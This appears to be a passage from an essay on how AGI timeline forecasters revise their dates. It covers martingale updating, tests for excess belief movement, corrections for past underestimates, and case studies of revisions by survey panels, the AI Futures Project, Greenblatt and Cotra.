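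In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used these limits to criticise a habit he had noticed in himself and others of becoming worried about AI when an impressive new model came out, even if they had expected a model about that good. Two years earlier, he had estimated a 5% chance that AI would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these estimates implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived. When he imagined facing a machine that outperformed people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He concluded that 5% had been too low, and soon more than doubled it.

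Carlsmith thinks the mistake comes from believing something without being able to picture it. In April 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated village, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading the paper about it made him feel more inclined to think that he lives in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so the paper should hardly have changed his view.

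A forecaster can check a timeline by imagining next year's likely results in some detail. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and is 90% sure that the next models will be on trend. If seeing those models would raise her estimate to 30%, it should already be at least 27% (90% of 30%), even if she would drop to zero in the other case. Mowshowitz asked a similar question of people who revised their dates in November: "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?"

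The check assumes that the forecaster's later judgement will be better than her present one. Someone who is afraid of flying may know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to defend an old number. If last year's 1% was careless, the forecaster should replace it with whatever now seems right, even if the change is far larger than the old forecast allowed for.

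### Forecasts that drift without error

Bayesian forecasters should expect their updates to average zero, but they can still expect to move in one direction most of the time, as long as the rare moves in the other direction are large enough to make up for it. People often state this rule too strongly. For example, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which compares how individual forecasters' dates have moved, includes the remark that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update."

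Suppose a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to 50% when

t = log 0.5 / log 0.9 = 6.6 years

If a year passes without the milestone, the calculation for the years ahead is the same, so the median is again 6.6 years away. The median date has moved a year later even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

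| Forecast | At the start | After a quiet year (90% likely) | After arrival in the first year (10% likely) | Average of the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within seven years of the start | 52% | 47% | 100% | 52% |
| Mean arrival, in years from the start | 9.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Median arrival, in years from the start | 6.6 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

The martingale rule applies to the probability for a fixed deadline and to the mean date, but not necessarily to the median, which is the figure people usually quote. There is a 59% chance that the first five years will all be quiet, so this forecaster will probably announce a later median five years in a row, and critics will probably accuse them of always putting AI the same distance away.

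Forecasts can drift towards earlier arrival too. A forecaster might think AGI will take five more years of steady progress, with a 20% chance each year that progress stalls for decades. Their probability of AGI by the end of those five years is 0.8^5, or 33%. Each year without a stall raises it, to 41%, then 51%, 64% and 80%. The chance of seeing all four rises is 41%. Each year the forecaster can be 80% confident that the probability will rise, but can't add the rise to the forecast in advance, because a stall would send the probability almost to zero.

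Something similar happens with most forecasts that aren't at 50%. In January 2022, Metaculus users gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning re-election as president of France. Somebody who agreed would have expected most of the news before the vote to favour him. If good news would raise their forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, the rule requires good news to be twice as likely as bad.

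A steady trend in someone's probabilities is weak evidence that they forecast badly, because good forecasters drift too. Eliezer Yudkowsky has mocked people who revise their beliefs slowly in predictable directions, and he thinks a sane person's beliefs should look more like a random walk. He is right that sluggish forecasters drift, since someone who takes in only half of each piece of evidence will keep moving the same way as they absorb the rest. Calibration is better evidence than drift. If the things a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 95% of the time, the forecaster has been too cautious.

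A crowd that keeps moving towards someone's view doesn't show that the person was a better forecaster either. Suppose a crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while an overconfident forecaster gives each one 99%. Nine of the events happen, and the crowd moves towards the forecaster's view on each of those as the evidence comes in. But because the forecaster also gave 99% to the event that didn't happen, their Brier score is 0.098, against 0.090 for the crowd (lower is better). People who have always had short timelines have seen many others come round to their view in 2026. Showing whether they were better forecasters or only more confident requires scoring all their forecasts, including those that AI would do things it still hasn't done.

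Drift can't explain every run of revisions. In the examples above, the forecaster moved after something they had thought likely, such as a quiet year or a year without a stall. A surprise is a result they had thought unlikely. If someone's forecasts are well calibrated and independent, four results in a row will exceed their medians one time in 16, and their 90th percentiles one time in 10,000. A forecaster who sees four results in a row above their 90th percentiles has either underestimated progress or counted one surprise several times.

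### How much movement is too much

A forecaster can also go wrong by changing their mind too much in both directions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test for this that needs only a record of the forecaster's probabilities. Total movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest when the probability p is 50% and zero once the answer is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected total movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

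The proof takes one line. For a change from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

By the martingale property, p′ averages out to p, so the right-hand side averages out to zero.

Two coin tosses show how this works, with movement measured as the sum of squared changes in probability. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The average of the two is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. On average, the movement in a forecaster's probabilities should equal the reduction in their uncertainty.

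Now suppose a forecaster revises her probability that an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2028 three times in a year.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 20% to 45% | 0.0625 | −0.0875 |
| 45% to 35% | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Total | 0.0825 | −0.0175 |

She has moved back and forth and is slightly less certain than when she started. A rational forecaster could easily do this if the year's evidence conflicted, though an overreacting one would do it too. Augenblick and Rabin prove a limit on how much a rational person's beliefs are likely to move before a question is settled. For someone who starts at 30%, the movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.5. She would need about forty changes as large as her biggest one to reach that. The true limit is probably lower, but her three revisions are still far below it.

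It is even harder to show that one person is moving too little. The forecaster waiting for a stall could rationally take very small steps upwards for years, so no single path can be too smooth to be rational. The test becomes useful when somebody pools many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others.

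Critics of AI forecasters usually know only the forecasters' median dates, and the test doesn't work on dates. A change of 30 points in a probability is always large because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but dates have no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of changes in an expected quantity could be likely for a rational person with suitable beliefs about the possible outcomes. Someone whose median goes from 2029 to 2033 and back to 2030 may hardly have changed their mind. To judge them, a critic would need their probabilities for a fixed year at each revision.

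The test can also miss a consistent bias in one direction. Suppose a forecaster at 20% will rise to 30% on average, violating the martingale property. The formula gives (0.4 − 1) × (0.2 − 0.3), or 0.06 of excess movement, so the test would detect the error with enough such cases. But at 50% the formula always gives zero, and above 50% the same upward bias produces too little movement. Averaging the signed changes across many forecasts is therefore a better way to look for a one-way bias.

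Uncertainty about a date should also shrink on average. A member of the AI Futures Project, answering a reader, expected the group's uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive to go down in an average year, "or else we're messing something up", though it could easily go up in any particular year.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

A forecaster may react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was to have come from each. When the decks were almost identical, the card was very weak evidence, but people treated it as about twice as strong as it was. When the decks were very different, people treated the card as weaker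 evidence than it was.

In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers. People judged the strength of the evidence about right when the card had a 64% chance of matching its deck, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.8. On the curve, people would treat a ratio of 1.1 as nearly 1.2, and a ratio of 10 as only about 5. Someone who starts at 20% and sees evidence with a ratio of 10 should move to 71%, but with the typical error they would move only to 57%.

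This happens because people can usually tell which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they guess a moderate strength. The pattern also appeared outside the card experiment. Basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, when they matter much more. Prices in sports betting and stock options moved too much when the outcome was far off, and too little or about the right amount as the outcome came closer and the news became more informative.

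Most evidence about when AGI will arrive is weak, because any one product launch or benchmark score is only loosely related to a date years away. If AI forecasters behave like the people in these experiments, they will change their dates too much after ordinary releases and too little after something like METR's assessment of Anthropic. Underreacting to strong evidence would also produce runs of surprises. A forecaster who updates only half as much as they should still expects too little progress when the next result arrives, so it surprises them again.

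Nobody has tested AI forecasters for this. The theory assumes that people notice the evidence and know which conclusion it supports, and AI forecasters may not meet those conditions. Someone who ignores small improvements can't overreact to them. Forecasters also disagree about what the evidence supports, since a result such as AI's programming contest win can be a reason for either earlier or later dates.

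### Correcting for past errors

A forecaster who has been too low several times can estimate how much of the error is likely to recur. Suppose she has made four forecasts of time horizons, and the results beat them by one doubling on average. Part of that may be a lasting bias in how she forecasts, and part may be luck. Before seeing the results, she thought her bias could go either way, with a standard deviation of one doubling. She also expects each result to contain random noise, again with a standard deviation of one doubling. If both follow a bell curve, her best estimate of the bias is

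correction = average past error × s² / (s² + v)

where s is the prior spread of the bias and v is the variance of the noise that remains after averaging. For n results,

v = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

where σ is the noise in a single result and ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two of them.

| How the four results are related | v | Doublings to add to future forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.25 | 0.80 |
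| Partly related (ρ = 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.62 |
| Really one surprise (ρ = 1) | 1 | 0.50 |

The forecaster never adds the full doubling, because some of the average error was probably luck. Her estimate of her bias is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.45 doublings if the results are independent and 0.71 if they are really one surprise. Her new forecasts should therefore have wider ranges as well as higher medians.

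Collecting more results doesn't help much if they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, four results carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and going from four to forty would raise the correction only from 0.62 to 0.66.

The source of her error matters more than how correlated the four results were. If she started from too low a level, adding 0.8 doublings moves every date earlier by the same amount, which is 5.6 months with a doubling time of seven months. But if each of the four forecasts was for one year ahead and she had the growth rate wrong, she should add 0.8 doublings to every future year, which shortens her doubling time from 7 months to 4.8. An 80% horizon of one working month, which was 40 months away from May 2026 at the old rate, would then be about 27 months away. Even if the four results were really one surprise, correcting the growth rate would put it 31 months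 away, still more than three months earlier than correcting only the level for four independent results.

If she has already refitted her trend to the four results, the new trend includes most of the correction, so adding 0.8 doublings to it would count the same evidence twice.

When forecasters can find the cause of an error, they should fix it rather than add a constant correction to their later forecasts. Cotra attributed her low January forecast for 2026 to a rule of thumb that time horizons double about twice a year. In 2025 they had doubled roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from 5 hours to 54 by December 2026, rather than the 24 she forecast. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven. After that change, she had no reason to add a general correction for being too low.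 Her higher March forecast may have overshot, which is a risk of relying on a single fast year.

### Counting the surprises

Some forecasters have long argued for adjusting forecasts before the next surprise. After models beat expectations on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2022, one suggestion was that human-level AI would probably also come sooner than forecast, because the errors all went the same way. The reply was that a few results shouldn't count for much, and that an earlier analysis of Metaculus AI questions had found weak signs that forecasters overestimated progress.

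The corrected forecasts would mostly have done better on hard mathematics and coding in the following four years, but not in every case. AI Digest's readers were right about FrontierMath in 2025 and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so raising their forecasts to correct for other people's underestimates would have made both worse. Forecasters should base a correction on their own record on similar questions. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold have a much stronger reason to adjust than someone who expected AI to win it.

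Correlated results make surprises in AI hard to count. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld, which test mathematics and computer use, rise and fall with scores on three coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. This is probably because all five partly measure the same general capability. One unusually good model can therefore beat five forecasts on the same day. These count as close to one surprise in the formula, so the forecaster should correct by about half of the average error.

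But a shared cause doesn't always make the evidence weaker. If all five forecasts were too low because the forecaster assumed an outdated growth rate, the next five will be too low for the same reason. That shared error is the bias she is trying to estimate. The formula's correlation should include only shared luck that won't recur, such as a training run that happened to go very well. Results from several companies over several years help distinguish bias from luck, since the same luck is unlikely to affect them all.

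Memory is a less obvious source of error. People remember Olympiad gold and a solved Millennium Prize problem far better than a benchmark that rose slightly less than they expected. Suppose an unbiased forecaster makes 20 forecasts whose random errors have a standard deviation of one doubling. If she later remembers only the four results that beat her forecasts by the most, those forecasts will have been too low by about 1.3 doublings on average. That is more than in the worked example, even though she should not adjust her forecasts.

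Public predictions can be misleading in the opposite direction. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluated specific predictions about 2025 made since 2023 and found that most overestimated AI. The author warns of a selection effect, because people who publish striking predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive AI. People therefore seem too optimistic when judged by famous predictions and too pessimistic when judged by famous achievements. A forecaster can avoid both problems by scoring every forecast they recorded, including the dull ones.

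Other forecasters make no standing correction and expect their dates to move both ways. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April 2026 revision "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Recent revisions give this view some support. Most of the people followed in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* moved their dates later during 2025, and all those who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

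These forecasters have moved their timelines in both directions, which counts against the idea that they are always too slow. But people who overreact to every quarter's news also move both ways, so this doesn't show that the forecasters respond to evidence well. The reasons for each move are more informative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his timelines in August 2025, when time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, around 50% faster than the historical rate but well short of the jump he had thought plausible. He shortened them in early 2026 after models did large software projects that he hadn't expected. Each time, he was responding to a new result he could compare with an earlier expectation.

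The agreement in early 2026 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of those forecasters had seen the same few models and many of them read one another's work. Ten people who moved their dates earlier after Opus 4.6 are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The visualization presents the pattern of other people's revisions as a reason to revise now. That is sensible for forecasters who have been slow to look at the models, but those who have already taken the models into account would mostly be counting the same evidence again.

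By November, Mowshowitz thought forecasters were right to shorten their timelines, but he worried that some had gone too far and were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. A forecaster embarrassed by a string of underestimates can overcorrect, especially if everyone around them is overcorrecting too. If they write down how large a correction they made and why they chose that size, they can at least check it against the next few results.

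### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Forecasters can't directly measure their bias on AGI dates yet. Because AGI hasn't arrived, the only date forecasts anyone can score are those that said it would be here by now, and all of them were too early. That would be true whether forecasters' dates were generally too early or too late. Any correction for bias therefore has to come from forecasts on other questions, and it may not apply to AGI dates.

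How much a corrected growth rate shortens a forecaster's AGI timeline depends on how much of that timeline they expect benchmark progress to take. Suppose someone expects AGI in ten years, with models taking four years to reach the required benchmark scores and six more to acquire judgement and reliability that benchmarks don't measure. If they correct their growth rate as in the worked example, the four years shrink to 2.7, and their AGI forecast shortens to 8.7 years. Someone who also expects AGI in ten years, but thinks it will follow as soon as models reach those scores, would move to 6.8 years with the same correction.

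The first forecaster might also have been too slow about the six years, but errors on benchmarks are poor evidence of that. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were at least as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected them sooner, so their longer timelines evidently didn't come from underestimating the next year's scores. As Todd acknowledges, most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now, so those who underestimated progress in mathematics didn't underestimate everything.

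Cotra's March revision shows that a large change in a capability forecast can leave a timeline forecast unchanged. She raised her forecast for the year-end time horizon more than fourfold, but left the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, the same as in January. She thought full automation would take a surprising amount of progress in research judgement and creativity, where AI still seemed worse than people. Other forecasters had told her in January that 10% seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again, and she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out automation that year.

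Greenblatt described a similar revision for Redwood Research in early 2026. He had underestimated AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks by more than two doublings, but his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 didn't quite double. That probability would have risen much more if he had thought those tasks were most of what AI researchers do.

Errors about revenue probably carry over better than errors about benchmark scores, since customers pay for work that AI does outside a test. Errors about how much AI speeds up research bear even more directly on the milestones in many forecasts. For predicting when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, the speed-up that surprised Lifland and colleagues in November is more relevant than benchmark scores. But it is one estimate from one company. If the prior spread is as large as the noise, one result justifies correcting future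 forecasts of the speed-up by half the error.

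## How forecasters have revised their dates, 2016 to 2026

Several forecasters have published enough dates over the past decade for readers to check how they revise them. Readers can catch most mistakes by asking five questions. Did the forecaster write down the old forecast before the news arrived? Did the milestone stay the same? Did the forecast change because of a new fact about AI, or only because of a new way of modelling it? Was the change in proportion to the evidence? Did the forecaster count any evidence twice?

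### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will outperform people at every task and when every occupation will be fully automatable. Each date in the table is the year by which the pooled answers give a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

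The forecast date for machines that can do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sandkühler and colleagues asked about the same milestones in both surveys, so the two sets of answers can be compared. But AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading venues, rather than following the same people, so the surveys can't show how any one person's view changed, or why. A change in who answers could move the date by itself, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect these machines sooner than those who studied in North America. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, though researchers from the four new ones gave similar answers.

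The 13-year shift was much larger than the shift for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the dates moved later. Part of the difference comes from how far away the dates were. Measured from 2023, the forecast for automating every task fell from 37 years away to 24, a cut of about a third. The forecast for automating every occupation also fell by about a third, from 141 years away to 93. For a task six years away, a one-year shift is a cut of a sixth. Proportionally, then, the distant dates moved about twice as much as the near ones, rather than 13 times as much. A researcher could defend the remaining difference by arguing that ChatGPT, as a single system that could do many kinds of work, was better evidence about full automation than about laundry.

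The wording of the questions affected forecasts more than the year's news did. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents to name a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half to give a probability for each of three years. In 2023, the first group put the 50% date for AI being able to do every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts used both wordings in both surveys, so the wording can't explain the revision, but the headline date could easily have been several years earlier or later with different wording. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress at the same rate gives a median of 19 years.

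Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, identifies two further steps that need judgement when turning the answers into one date: fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves. AI Impacts averages the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the date the typical researcher gave.

Surveys can also be published long after the forecasts were made. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in late 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. When the results appeared in 2026, the answers were at least a year old and couldn't reflect most of the news that had led other forecasters to revise their dates.

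### Asking the same people twice

Researchers can use the LEAP panel to track how individuals' forecasts change. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

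| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 on a ten-level scale is larger than it sounds, because it is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability from the electricity level to the agriculture level. The superforecasters moved nearly twice as far, to about where the experts had started.

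Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest, and in both directions. Over the nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level, indicating a more favorable view of AI's prospects, and 11% fell by more than a level. Some of them may have interpreted the same news differently. Others may have answered a loosely defined question differently the second time, which would add noise to each person's change without affecting the average much.

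LEAP does well on two of the five questions, because the panelists' first answers were on record and the institute asked them the same question both times. It is harder to say whether the change was proportionate. Between the two surveys, an AI model reached the coding score that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. Someone who thinks such scores are closely related to AI's effect on society should probably have moved by more than 0.20, while someone who thinks they are nearly irrelevant could have left their forecast unchanged.

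The question the institute repeated was about impact, although its summary was titled *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. There were no earlier LEAP answers to compare with the AGI dates of 2050 and 2047, so those dates can't show whether the panelists had changed their timelines.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first survey, the institute also described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes can differ a lot from a probability.

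Suppose panelists are asked what share of the panel will call progress rapid. One is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both might answer 23%, although the first thinks unmistakably rapid progress is almost impossible. The second could also reasonably answer zero, because that is the most likely share.

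The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report in December 2025 after several people, including the blogger titotal, criticised the wording. It has also corrected *Introducing LEAP*. In the new version, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match.

One critic also objected that even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, so panelists who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

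The distinction between votes and probabilities would matter more if the institute repeated the question. A rise from 23% to 35% could mean that panelists expected faster progress, or only that they expected their colleagues to use the word "rapid" more freely. The institute avoided this problem in its 2026 AGI question by asking for the probability that most of the panel would agree AGI exists.

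### The AI Futures Project's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have recorded their revisions in unusual detail. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates they held through January 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that by April the medians had moved earlier by a year and a half, and the last row of the table subtracts that amount.

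| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo made his largest revisions before 2021. His median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. But these dates are not all for the same milestone. The first two are rough conversions of the probabilities he gave for human-level AI by 2040. The November date was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so some of the 20-year change may be due to the new milestone. In 2023, he was forecasting when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, so that forecast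 isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones either.

In 2022, Lifland moved his median ten years earlier because, he says, he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. By mid-2024 he had moved it another 15 years earlier, to 2035, though he no longer remembers exactly why. He thinks GPT-4 probably contributed, and perhaps a revision by Ajeya Cotra. He also attributes the last three of those years partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

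In 2021, Lifland had discounted the views of such people because he thought anyone drawn to AI safety was likely to expect AI soon. Neither policy is unreasonable, since colleagues may know something useful. But someone who adopts a colleague's date should find out what evidence it rests on. Otherwise they may read about the same evidence a month later and revise their date for it again.

Kokotajlo's record raises the same issue. His median fell to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, citing an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing, though he suspected he liked the argument because a slowdown in pretraining (a model's initial training on huge amounts of data) had already shaped his intuitions. That August he moved it to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all pushed their forecasts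 back in the summer of 2025, but an outsider shouldn't have counted them as three independent forecasters.

In 2025, Lifland moved his dates later, largely because of changes to the group's timelines model. He added two years in July, after the group corrected the model and METR found that AI slowed programmers down. He added another two in November because of early results from the replacement model. A better model is a good reason to revise a forecast, but rebuilding a model adds no new facts about AI, and the new version may have its own errors.

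He had also adjusted for possible errors in the original model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. In April 2025 he set his own median at 2030. In August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues published their next update, he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment and that 2030 looked more accurate. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, would arrive in 2027. If they are right, the original model's date was too late and his adjustment increased the error.

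In August the group also decided that its forecasts would assume no deliberate slowdown of AI by governments or companies. It had never settled whether its earlier dates allowed for one. Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about seven months earlier, from mid-2028 to November 2027. If his April date allowed for a slowdown, part of that shift came from the new assumption.

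In November, Lifland and colleagues quoted Kokotajlo's August forecast alongside the new one for the same milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. They named METR's report as the most important single reason for the change.

The April revision may have counted some evidence twice. The group cited both METR's trend and its own estimate that events were moving at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's contribution to research speed was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The reply strengthens the case that progress was fast, but the 65% estimate still overlapped with METR's trend to the extent that it came from benchmarks.

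Newspapers made a different mistake when they reported that the group had moved its forecast later. As the AI Futures Project complained, several compared 2027, the year it had previously considered most likely, with its new model's output at median settings. Some also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website was using Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025, and Lifland's about three and a half.

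### Greenblatt's response to GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these to 15% and 45%. He had thought at the start of the year that the best models might have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

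Redwood Research's post on the revision gives enough of his reasoning for readers to check it. For AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, its time horizon would have to double every 96 days. He expected it to double about every 170 days, so he gave the milestone a 25% chance of happening by then. Once AI reached it, he thought AI would probably need more than another year to automate research engineering, and perhaps three to 18 months more to automate the rest of the research.

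This explains why his odds for 2029 fell by nearly half, while his odds for 2033 fell by less than a fifth. With several years of slower progress, AI would miss the 2029 deadline but might still meet the 2033 one. He also saw an argument for raising the 2033 odds, because another year of fairly fast progress made the trend more trustworthy, but he decided that the reasons for lowering them were stronger.

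A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too much to one model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, which would make it poor evidence of how good a model the company could build. This is a fair warning about any single release, but Greenblatt had also looked at the other models released that year. GPT-5 prompted his revision but was only part of the evidence for it.

By early 2026, his probability for the end of 2028 was back up to about 26%, nearly the same as 14 months earlier. He was responding to different evidence each time, so the return to the earlier figure doesn't make the August revision a mistake.

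The size of Greenblatt's next revision is harder to justify from the trend alone. In a comment on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, he gave a median of early 2031 for full automation. Another reader calculated that this median was about two years earlier than before, although the latest trend brought the month-long milestone only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had projected in August. He replied that he had also come to expect AI to speed up research more, and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons to start sooner. On the reader's figures, those expectations accounted for about three-quarters of the revision. He soon decided that his timelines should be slightly longer.

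### Why the same news can move two people apart

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt moved their forecasts to later dates even though time horizons were growing faster than their historical average. One of the AI Futures Project's modellers pointed out that the right update depended on a forecaster's starting probability. Someone who had given AGI a 50% chance by 2027 should have lowered that estimate a little, while someone who had given it 10% or less should probably have raised theirs.

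In a made-up example, two forecasters agree about what each pace of progress would mean but disagree about which pace is likely.

| Pace of progress | Chance of seeing this year's results | Chance of AGI by 2028 | First forecaster's prior | Second forecaster's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fast | 60% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Explosive | 20% | 80% | 50% | 5% |

Before the year's results, the first forecaster gives AGI by 2028 a 48% chance and the second gives it 9%. Afterwards, Bayes' rule lowers the first forecaster's probability to 37% and raises the second's to 17%, even though they have seen the same results and agree on how to interpret them. The results are evidence against the explosive pace, which the first forecaster had favored, and stronger evidence against the slow pace, which the second had favored. A critic therefore needs to know a forecaster's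 old distribution to judge whether they moved in the right direction.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, and gave a median date of about 2050. Her January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence give probabilities for the end of 2026, including 10% for nearly full automation of AI research and 5% for an AI better than the top human expert in every field. They don't include a date comparable to the 2050 median. A 5% chance within a year suggests that her median had moved much earlier, but the forecasts don't show how far.

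She began by scoring her forecasts for 2025. They were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue, the reverse of the errors she thought people usually made. Lowering all her benchmark forecasts for 2026 in response would have made her time horizon forecast, which soon proved too low, even less accurate.

Her revenue forecast contains an arithmetic error. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, and described this as roughly a fivefold increase, matching her best estimate of the previous year's growth. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. She had recognised that she was underestimating revenue growth, but the error undid much of her correction.

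In March, she raised her year-end time horizon forecast from 24 hours to more than 100 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly more than double what her January forecast implied. If she had raised only the starting level and kept the January growth rate, she would have predicted about 50 hours. A forecast of 100 also required faster growth, with the time horizon doubling every three and a half months or less.

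She had other reasons to expect that, including AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). But one noisy measurement contributed to both the higher level and the faster rate. The late November figure was closer to 50 than to 100.

Cotra's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year stayed at 10%. The higher time horizon forecast amounts to about two extra doublings, or eight months of progress at four months per doubling. Someone who thought automation depended only on time horizons should therefore have moved its date about eight months earlier. Cotra's doubts about AI's research judgement gave her a reason to move it less. But automation presumably depends on coding ability to some extent, and a forecaster who leaves a long-term forecast unchanged after every near-term surprise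 will eventually have ignored a lot of evidence.

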